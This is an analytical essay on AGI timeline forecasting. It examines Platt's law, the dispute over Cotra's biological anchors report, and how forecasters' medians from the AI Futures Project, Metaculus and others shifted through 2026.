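Several readers thought the quickest way to assess Yudkowsky's argument was to check whether Platt's law was true. Kokotajlo commented on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that this seemed to be "a big crux", meaning a question whose answer might settle the disagreement. As he understood the argument, Cotra's model had enough free inputs to produce a wide range of dates, and hidden biases had determined which one it gave. If most forecasters had said ten years or sixty, there would be less reason to think a bias toward thirty years had influenced her choices. He posted a graph of the predictions that AI Impacts had collected.

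Matthew Barnett, another commenter, added a line to the graph showing where each prediction would be if Platt's law held exactly. He thought the law looked "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the lenient standard he felt a half-joking law deserved. Charlie Steiner thought the data were barely adequate even after 1994, but that they showed a plausible median of about 35 years from then on.

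A graph like this tends to make the law look better supported than it is. Nobody predicts that AI will arrive in a year that has already passed, so the bottom edge of the points has to rise by about a year each year, parallel to Barnett's line, even if the typical predicted date hardly moves.

Karnofsky doubted that a line fitted to the data would be very close to the law. He expected the line to put AGI more than thirty years away for a forecast made in 2020. Barnett then fitted a line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. Alexander reports that Barnett agreed the result did not look great for Platt's law and that Karnofsky had been right about its direction.

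Least squares gives extreme values a lot of influence, because an error of 200 years counts 400 times as much as an error of ten. Barnett therefore refitted the line without predictions later than 2100. The new line was closer to the law, and the median distance was 25 years. He described the cutoff as "super arbitrarily" chosen. Removing the latest dates always shortens the typical distance, and it affects recent forecasts more, because the cutoff is 90 years away for a forecast made in 2010 and 140 years away for one made in 1960.

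AI Impacts' median was 30 years without such trimming. Steiner's 35 and Barnett's 25 come from the same data, which shows roughly how much the result depends on the choice of period and cutoff. All three figures are compatible with "a few decades", and none is precise enough to make a forecast of exactly thirty years suspicious.

### Karnofsky's and Alexander's answers

Karnofsky's main reply to the argument from the law was that Yudkowsky had exaggerated how precise the law was and how closely the report matched it. Karnofsky's own median for transformative AI was 40 years away, around 2060, even though he relied heavily on Cotra's method. He also knew several people who had used the same report and arrived at medians of 15 years or less, so its readers evidently did not have to settle on thirty. But this range also gives Yudkowsky some support, because a method compatible with both 15 and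 40 years leaves a lot to the user's judgment.

Karnofsky thought a milder objection would have been fairer, that Cotra's date falls suspiciously within the "few decades" range forecasters have long favored. He answered that being compared to Moravec shouldn't embarrass Cotra. He argued that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively good for its time, because most people then thought such machines were nowhere near. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec's forecast looks even better.

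This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because the sooner he expects AGI, the less wrong he must consider the earlier forecasters. But Karnofsky's defense assumes that his own AI timeline is roughly right, which is what they disagreed about. Someone who says every year that AGI is thirty years away will also be exactly right once, thirty years before it arrives, without knowing anything about AI. So even if the old forecasts prove fairly accurate, that would not show that the forecasters had good reasons for them.

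Karnofsky also objected to treating 2050 as a precise prediction. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it useful. If training a brain-sized network by brute force becomes affordable in a certain year, somebody will probably have found that route to AGI or a cheaper one by then. On this view, the calculation gives something close to a latest date, so Cotra's 2050 would mean "within thirty years" rather than "in thirty years", and her best guess should have been earlier.

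Cotra did not go that far. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she says that her method seems to give estimates that are too late, but that other problems push the other way. For example, developers might need better data or more testing as well as money, especially in the next few years. She decided to treat the result as a rough central estimate, and admitted that she did so by weighing "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in her head. The arithmetic did not require her to treat an approximate upper limit as the middle of the range, so if a feeling for what sounds reasonable influenced the date, it seems more likely to have done so here than in the rate of algorithmic progress.

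Alexander called the argument from Platt's law "kind of a low blow" and said that the law isn't exact, since Moravec and Kurzweil had both given dates 22 years ahead. He also considered two weaker versions. The first is that the average predicted date moves forward by about a year each year, which seemed roughly true to him when he compared 1960 with the present, but not obviously true after 1980. The second is that predictions are typically about thirty years ahead. Barnett's trimmed data gave a typical distance of 25 years, and Cotra's forecast was 32 years ahead. Alexander asked whether this seven-year difference was enough to exempt her forecast from the criticism, but did not answer.

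Alexander did take the underlying worry seriously. He was at first encouraged that Cotra's date was so close to the median of 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and not far from the date in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. But if everyone favors dates a few decades away for the same psychological reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence. The Metaculus forecasters could also have read Cotra's report, though the researchers surveyed in 2016 could not. Alexander hardly changed his own forecast, because the report gave about the date he already expected. The dates would also have matched if the report simply reflected a common opinion.

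### What is left without the law

Another commenter, adamShimi, thought Kokotajlo was wrong to call the law a crux. He wrote that the arguments in the dialogue would be unaffected even if nobody had ever predicted AGI in thirty years. He noted that Yudkowsky mentions Platt only six times in about 20,000 words, and that the other side responds to the joke about tunable parameters with an exasperated "Eliezer", as though Yudkowsky knew he was being unfair. The foolish Humbali also spends much more time defending thirty years than the Open Philanthropy characters do.

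Yudkowsky's central argument, which doesn't involve the number thirty, is that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but they have no graph for the other two. He argues that they can't use the brain to fill this gap, because brains and computers use computation in very different ways. He adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet no one would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power and matched insects when it used as much power as an insect. Computation seemed to him reasonably close to meeting similar conditions.

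Yudkowsky also doubts that steady algorithmic progress can substitute for new ideas. He finds it absurd that researchers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He argues that this would follow if better algorithms halved the computation needed every two to three years.

Evidence from chess supports both sides. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with one about twenty years newer, and found that the newer software could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing power. The computing power needed had therefore halved every three and a half years, a slower rate than Cotra assumed. But he added that the old program could not reach the newer one's level with any realistic amount of computing power. Steady progress describes well how past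 achievements come to need less computing power, but AGI would be a new achievement. In the thread, Cotra defined the requirement as what a large team could manage with a few years of work and as much computing power as it wanted, which allows the team to invent better methods. By that definition, she thought AlphaGo's level had been within reach several years earlier at a significantly higher cost.

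The objections to Cotra's method would be worth discussing even if her median had been 2035 or 2090. Without Platt's law, Yudkowsky can still argue, perhaps correctly, that her calculation cannot date AGI. But he loses his explanation of why it gave 2050 rather than another year, and with it the suggestion that she was repeating a habit forecasters had had since the 1980s. Most of the evidence he offered for that charge about her reasoning was a loose regularity in other people's forecasts. Kokotajlo was therefore right that the law matters to the accusation of bias, and adamShimi was right that the objections to the method do not depend on it.

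The law also did not support Yudkowsky's argument that AGI would arrive well before 2050. If forecasters say thirty years out of habit, their dates could be too late or too early, and the forecasts that had already failed had all been too early. His imagined opponents ask why his way of thinking would not have led him to tell Moravec in 1988 that AGI would arrive even before 2010. He admits that the criticism has some weight, and that as a teenager he had a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" painted on it. By the end of the exchange, he argues only that biological estimates are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, but he still believes, for other reasons, that Cotra's dates are too late.

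## Forecasts since 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her forecast distance fell from 30 years to 18 in two years, a drift rate of −5 years per year. Under Platt's law, the distance would have stayed at 30 years and her median would have moved to 2052.

Neither of Cotra's dates was very firm. She wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her probabilities in 2020 had "bounced around quite a lot", and that on another day she would have given "meaningfully different numbers". Very short forecasts had also become much more common in the online community where she posted the update, she said, so their views may have partly influenced hers. Her new figures were 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. One reader commented that if AI had not arrived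 by 2036, these figures implied a 23% chance of it arriving in the next four years, which the reader thought was high.

Another reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, since other researchers were now suggesting one year. That assumption turned out to be the weakest part of her calculation.

### What was wrong with the 2020 calculation

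*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) found that most of the assumptions in Cotra's biological anchors report had held up. AI has improved mainly because companies trained it with more computation, as Cotra expected. She was nearly right about how much they would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Researchers have not needed the kind of fundamentally new approach that Yudkowsky thought would make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander also thinks the most plausible of her estimates, which assumes a brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days, is near the middle of her range, so using it alone would barely change her predicted date.

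Cotra's large mistake was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. She and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Effective computation is the amount of computation available multiplied by the gain from using it more efficiently. In 2025 John Crox checked the model against figures from the research group Epoch AI and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Efficiency had been improving by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%, so the computation needed for a given result was halving about every eight months.

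Cotra had relied mainly on the study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Matching that program had become an easy task, and later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is faster at the frontier. Cotra had also assumed a slower rate than the study found, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three.

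The simplified calculation from the previous section shows roughly how much each step mattered. It starts in 2020 with a gap of 12 factors of ten. The second and third rows below change only the algorithms and keep the 2.8-fold annual growth in computation that Cotra and Davidson's figures imply.

| Assumption | Growth in effective computation per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
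| Cotra and Davidson's rates | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every 16 months | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as Crox found | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both rates as Crox found | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The earlier version gave 2050 instead of 2042 because it assumed growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. Correcting the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the date by nine years. About four of those years are due to Cotra assuming a slower rate than the measured one, and the other five to the lack of any measurement at the frontier.

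The input Yudkowsky joked about was therefore important. Varying it within Cotra's range of two to three years hardly changed the date, but the true value was far outside that range. Because she considered only values she found plausible, she did not find out what would happen if all of them were wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic whom Alexander cites, had objected that the model used single values for such inputs instead of probability distributions. As a result, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now give.

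When Crox reran Davidson's model with the corrected figures, the model gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's method was sound but her date was about twenty years too late. The evidence for the growth rates is good, but AGI has not arrived, so the only check on the new date is that it "matches the current vibes", just as Cotra's original date matched the opinions of its time.

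The reruns provide what the 2021 dispute lacked, which is repeated forecasts from one method. The method gave about 2050 in 2020, 2043 in 2023 and 2030 in 2025, so its forecast distance fell from 30 years to 20 and then to 5, a drift rate of about −4 from the first run to the last. The three runs are not identical, because Davidson's version also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Still, Yudkowsky had predicted that people would keep publishing biological estimates thirty years out until just before the end, and so far the forecast distance has shrunk by much more than one year per calendar year.

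He was more successful with a different argument. He had said that AGI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find better ones. Alexander thinks existing methods are working sooner than Cotra thought.

### Two forecasters who kept a record

Daniel Kokotajlo, who called Platt's law a crux in 2021, and his colleague Eli Lifland have each published a longer series of forecasts than Cotra. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts up to January 2026. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

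| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Distance in years | Lifland's median | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | 52 | | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 | 39 |
| 2022 (Lifland in July, Kokotajlo in December) | 2027 | 5 | 2050 | 28 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3 | 2038 | 14 |
| December 2024 (Lifland), January 2025 (Kokotajlo) | 2027 | 2 | 2032 | 8 |
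| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2035 | 10 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | January 2035 | 9 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 3 | about mid-2033 | 7 |

The first few entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 but no median, which he and Lifland later guessed was 2070. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The April 2026 figures are the January dates moved by about a year and a half, the shift the group reported.

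Kokotajlo's forecast put AGI thirty years away in early 2020, and Lifland's must have passed thirty years shortly before July 2022, but neither stayed there. Kokotajlo's forecast fell from 52 years away in 2018 to five in December 2022. For the next two years he kept his forecast at 2027, so the time remaining shrank as the years passed, like Ben's in the invented example.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 within a year, a drift rate of about 3.5 years per year. Lifland's moved four years between April and November, a rate of about 7. Kokotajlo said an argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work had persuaded him, though he suspected that slower gains from training larger models had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland had found errors in the group's forecasting model.

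Progress had also fallen short of what some forecasters thought possible. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks by then. Instead, the length of tasks AI could complete was growing perhaps 50% faster than it had historically, with no very large jumps. After talking to Greenblatt that month, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029.

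These reasons are checkable, and they moved the date both earlier and later, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of naming one comfortable number. But Lifland also attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had corrected in the opposite direction, because he thought people who work on AI safety were more likely than others to believe AGI is near.

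Several newspapers made the 2025 postponement look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the year the group had thought most likely in April 2025, with a median from the new model. When a forecaster thinks AGI could take much longer than expected, the median is later than the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median at the time was already 2028. A drift rate is meaningful only if it is calculated from two medians or from two most likely years.

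The AI Futures Project separately forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is also easy to confuse with AGI. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland expected AGI about three years after the automated coder, so recording his coder date as his AGI date would shorten his forecast distance from seven years to four.

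### The forecasts of late 2026

In August 2026 the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They had not been clear about this before, and some of them had already been making that assumption. Such forecasts leave out the chance that governments or companies slow AI down. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update had raised this problem, writing that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that ignored regulation would look bad in hindsight.

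The largest change came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration from AI had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

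In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster, so the shortest median in the group was little more than a year away. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. It moved about three years earlier in about three months, a drift rate of −12 years per year.

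This change warrants caution, partly because it depended more on METR's report than on any other evidence. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for extending the trend. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and complained that many of them were only now believing what the companies had been telling them for months.

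Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also moved his date earlier. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he estimated five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 that October. The midpoints of these ranges give a drift rate of about −5. Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public dates may be somewhat earlier than his private ones.

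### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus combines dates from many people, who can revise them at any time. It has separate questions about "weakly general AI", which has to pass a less demanding set of tests, and the "first general AI system". The table compares the dates on the site's question list in August 2025 and July 2026.

| Question | Date in August 2025 | Distance in years | Date in July 2026 | Distance in years | Drift rate |
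|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | April 2027 | 1.7 | August 2028 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| First general AI system | July 2032 | 6.9 | October 2032 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

The forecast date for the easier target moved later by more than the time that had passed, while the date for the harder one barely changed. The first result looks like Platt's law with AGI always two years away instead of thirty. But a date that close tends to move later as months pass without the event, because forecasters have to rule out the early dates they had considered possible. The tests an AI must pass may also have made the date later, since an AI can be very capable before anyone gives it those particular tests.

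Metaculus forecasters also distinguish between the two targets, which they put about four years apart in July 2026. People who chose a number of years because it sounded reasonable would have less reason to make that distinction. Both sets of dates predate METR's report on Anthropic, and eleven months is too short to establish a trend in either.

### Who still expects a longer wait

Some forecasters have moved to dates within a few years, but the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI about 31 years away in the spring of 2026, once their answers allow for the chance that it does not arrive this century. Alexander says the current debate is over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that people with later dates mostly expect the present approach to AI to fail.

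Other critics accept the present approach but doubt that benchmarks measure useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that test designers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out the messier ones that make up most jobs. He compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

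Naam's evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but a few months at one company is a short record. Staff may also choose tasks for AI based on what they already trust it to do, so a slow rise could partly reflect their habits. METR's investigation instead measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Both findings could be right if AI speeds up research considerably but still fails at long, messy assignments.

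Even forecasters with early medians see some chance of a long wait. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, lowered his model's chance of an automated coder by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He was concerned, among other things, that AI's judgment and its tendency to do what people intend might improve more slowly than its technical skill. His revised figure implies a one in five chance of waiting more than eight years for the coder, and at least as great a chance of waiting that long for AGI.

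### Forecasts and the record of 2025 and 2026

Over these two years AI mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. METR's evaluations also show rapid gains in skills relevant to AI research, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these are getting harder to measure (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

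One of Todd's examples is a thirty-year forecast from the December 2024 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which mathematicians may need several years to confirm. If the solution is correct, it came less than two years after the survey. In most of the famous failures described earlier, the predicted date was too early, so a habit of forecasting thirty years can evidently be wrong in either direction.

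### Has a shorter distance replaced thirty years?

Two of Kokotajlo's forecasts are the best evidence for a version of Platt's law with an interval shorter than thirty years. In December 2022 he put AGI in 2027, and in January 2026 he put it in December 2030. Both dates were about five years away. The drift rate between them is 1.1, meaning that the predicted date moved back 1.1 years for each year that passed. Someone who had seen only those two forecasts might conclude that he always puts AGI five years away.

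The forecasts in between are evidence against this. His distance shrank to about two years by January 2025, grew again, and was down to three by April 2026. Lifland's distance has ranged from six to fourteen years since the start of 2024, and Hassabis's fell by about two-thirds in ten months. Across forecasters, median forecasts made in 2026 range from just over a year to about three decades, partly because the definitions differ. No single number fits them as well as thirty fit the public statements that AI Impacts collected.

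A few years of data could not establish a new constant. After three years, a forecaster who never changes the date and one who postpones it by a year every year are only three years apart, and Lifland's median moved by more than that in seven months of 2025. Adding forecasters helps less than it seems to, because many know one another and rely on the same measurements from METR. When one METR report moves several people's dates in the same week, those changes are closer to one observation than to several.

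Short forecasts are also easier to test because their dates soon pass, whereas someone who always says thirty years can repeat the forecast for most of a career before the first date arrives. If 2028 and 2029 pass without AGI, nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, and the same forecasters then say 2031, that will be good evidence for a version of Platt's law with a shorter interval.

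## Bias, reasonable uncertainty or coincidence

From about the 1990s until 2022, typical forecasts mostly put human-level AI between twenty and forty-five years away. Habit, vanity or social pressure may have led forecasters to those dates. They may also have known very little and reported that uncertainty honestly, which can produce the same dates. The match between Cotra's forecast and the number thirty, which started the dispute, may have been a coincidence. More than one of these explanations can be true, since forecasters with little evidence are easier to sway.

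### Ways to arrive at a comfortable date

Bostrom suggested that forecasters choose dates that are exciting but hard to check. If so, people who gain nothing from attention should not favor such dates. But survey respondents are usually anonymous, and their median forecasts between 2005 and 2011 were still mostly 24 to 45 years away. The desire for attention could still have shortened public forecasts, which predicted AGI about a decade sooner than surveys of similar people did. AI Impacts judged the evidence weak that people pick a fixed distance for personal benefit.

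The kind of date that attracts attention has also changed. In December 2025 Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, in which he asked people who knew Open Philanthropy to check his criticisms of it. In the comments, he complained that the title of *AI 2027* was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains. Another commenter defended the title because the alternatives would have attracted less attention. If both were right, the date that attracted the most attention in 2025 was one that anybody could check within three years, which doesn't fit Bostrom's explanation.

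Forecasters might also anchor on earlier forecasts, starting from a number they have heard and adjusting it too little. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, but the median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65.

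The effect of anchoring on AI forecasts depends on which number people remember. Somebody who remembers "2050" will still say roughly 2050 ten years later, so the drift rate will be near 0. Anchoring produces Platt's law only if people remember "thirty years" and forget when somebody said it. That could easily happen with a phrase people repeat in conversation, but is less likely among forecasters who work from tables of dated predictions.

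Forecasters also herd, moving their dates toward one another's. Lifland and Cotra both said that the people around them had probably influenced their forecasts. But herding only explains why the dates cluster, not why the cluster is thirty years away.

Not everyone follows a prominent forecaster. Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters had guessed what answers Open Philanthropy wanted. Someone replied that in 2022 superforecasters expected the largest AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, so people trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted much faster growth. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give somewhat more weight to the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters were honest and bad at forecasting AI.

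Yudkowsky charged that the model in Cotra's report could have been adjusted until its answer looked respectable. Cotra was open about how much she had left to judgment. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to lengthen the measured halving times for algorithms, and that she expected some readers to shorten them instead.

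Karnofsky acknowledged in 2021 that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra were inclined to choose later dates than the report alone suggested, because of a general "burden of proof" on claims that AGI will come soon. This is the clearest evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy adjusted dates for reasons outside the calculation. But the adjustment was toward later dates in general, not thirty years in particular, and Karnofsky's own median was forty years away.

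Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came before the inputs, if the method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this because a model helped him state and refine what he already thought.

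If forecasters adjust a model to protect a date, we would expect them to offset a correction to one input by changing another. When Crox corrected Davidson's growth rates in 2025, he made no offsetting change, and the date moved to 2030. But by then 2030 was a respectable answer, so he had no reason to protect a later one. It would be more informative to know what Cotra would have done in 2020 if she had learned that algorithms were improving much faster than she assumed.

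### What people told Yudkowsky about Open Philanthropy

An institution may also be reluctant to publish an alarming date. Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy had in effect adopted a median forecast of thirty years or more until AGI, used it to decide what to fund, and promoted it over sounder, shorter forecasts. He described himself as an outsider and asked for evidence that he was wrong, and several people who had worked with the foundation replied.

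One of them agreed that a median of about thirty years was a fair summary of the organization's view around 2020, but thought it left out a great deal. As this person remembered it, only Cotra's report gave that median. Another report, based on how long people had already been trying to build AGI, gave a much longer wait, and Davidson's later report gave a shorter one.

The most direct account of someone withholding a forecast comes from a commenter who recalled a private talk in 2018. According to the commenter, the hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would convince others that AI was worth getting involved in without convincing them that it was dangerous. If many people behaved this way, public forecasts were later than private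 ones, but for a reason other than concern about respectability. The account is one person's memory, and the unnamed hosts may not have been Open Philanthropy staff.

Another commenter wished that people with secret beliefs would publish hashes of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It lets the writer prove later what the text was without revealing it beforehand. A hashed forecast from 2018 would show whether its author had privately expected AGI sooner than the public forecasts suggested.

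Davidson's report appeared two months after ChatGPT. Someone who had worked on the engineering for the report wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results, and an almost final version was ready well before ChatGPT. This account suggests that Open Philanthropy didn't hold the report back until short timelines had become more respectable, as a cynic could conclude from the publication date.

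Another commenter said that the foundation's reports of this kind usually took over a year, partly because experts reviewed them before publication. The commenter doubted that a large, dysfunctional organization could notice a change in public opinion, reverse its policy and publish a polished report within two months. This testimony shows that ChatGPT did not prompt the report's conclusions. Someone might still have hurried more over a less alarming report, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence of this.

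The foundation also tried to avoid influencing the researchers it paid. A researcher at a center it funded once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, but they declined to answer because they did not want grantees to fit their beliefs to the foundation's. The researcher was frustrated and argued with them. Staff evidently thought such pressure was possible, though the researcher doubted that funding mattered as much as the foundation's reputation for good thinking.

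One reply was evidently from Karnofsky, since its author had overseen the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He confirmed that his median in 2021 was 2060, but he had also put the chance by 2036 at no less than 10% and could sympathize with people who said 40% or 50%. By the time of his reply, he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He knew of very few people who had publicly contradicted his 2021 view with equally specific and more accurate forecasts, though he said Kokotajlo had been more correct in one exchange.

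Karnofsky also wrote that he had spent significant time on what the foundation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. Another commenter thought that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at cases where AGI arrived in less than thirty years, and cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 10% and called that belief important to his priorities. The foundation was therefore willing to discuss early dates in public, even though its best-known median was thirty years away.

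Yudkowsky did not accept such statements as a defense. He compared them to a well-dressed passenger's announcement, aboard a sinking ship, that there is a 10% chance it will sink within a week. His complaint is about the effect of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, and it would apply equally if the foundation had reached them honestly.

His account of the motives rests mostly on how he expects institutions to behave. He said that Open Philanthropy held a contest for critiques of its views and gave all the money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. A commenter replied that this was limited evidence, because the cryptocurrency company FTX had started the contest before collapsing and, in the commenter's impression, Open Philanthropy was not excited about the entries. The commenter added that one could just as plausibly argue that the foundation would want outside forecasters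 to be more extreme than itself, so that its own views looked moderate.

Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, also played down social pressure, writing in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his difference with Yudkowsky had less to do with social effects on what they said than with other causes. But he was writing about the danger from superintelligence, and people may feel differently about publishing a date for AGI.

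### Honest forecasts can also keep moving

An unbiased forecaster can say "thirty years" every year. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery nobody can predict, and the chance of making it is 2.3% each year. The chance of going n years without it is 0.977ⁿ, which falls to 50% after about thirty years. If thirty years pass and nobody has made the discovery, the chance is still 2.3% a year, so the median is again thirty years away. This forecaster has a drift rate of 1 and obeys Platt's law exactly.

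Even a long run of failures would be only weak evidence that such a forecaster was foolish or dishonest. If AGI had a 2.3% chance of arriving each year from 1956 onward, there would have been a 20% chance of reaching 2026 without it.

Yudkowsky's preferred answer is "I don't know". He says he told Cotra essentially this, and also that her timelines were too long. But people who want a date can usually infer one. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for Yudkowsky from a 2017 bet and a December 2022 tweet, both partly jokes. Anyone who answers a survey has to convert their uncertainty into a year in a similar way, and the year they give will depend on the form of that uncertainty.

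For example, a forecaster in 2020 might be sure that AGI will arrive by 2080 but have no idea when. They spread their belief evenly over the next sixty years, so their median is 2050. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, only the years from 2040 to 2080 remain, and their median becomes 2060. The median has moved ten years later in twenty years, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

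Some forecasters might know only that researchers have been trying to build AGI for n years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2), which falls with each failure. The probability of m further failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is 50% when m = n + 1. The median wait is therefore about as long as the field has existed. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, the wait was about 30 years in 1986 and 65 in 2021.

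Forecasters did not follow that rule for long, if at all. In 1972 it gives a wait of about 16 years, but Michie's respondents gave 50. In 2016 it gives about 60 years, but the median in the AI Impacts survey was 45. The researchers surveyed in 2016 probably took account of progress as well as the years of failure.

Cotra's own probabilities would also have moved her date later. *Biological Anchors* puts the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 27% in 2040. If transformative AI has not arrived by then and Cotra has learned nothing else, the median of the remaining 73% would be about 2074, because more than a fifth of her original probability was for dates after 2100 or for never.

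The table compares these four ways of being uncertain, assuming the forecaster learns nothing between 2020 and 2040 except that AGI has not arrived.

| What the forecaster believes | Median in 2020 | Distance in years | Median in 2040 | Distance in years | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2.3% chance every year | 2050 | 30 | 2070 | 30 | 1 |
| Equally likely in any year from 2020 to 2080 | 2050 | 30 | 2060 | 20 | 0.5 |
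| The wait will be as long as the field's age | 2084 | 64 | 2124 | 84 | 2 |
| Cotra's probabilities | 2052 | 32 | 2074 | 34 | 1.1 |

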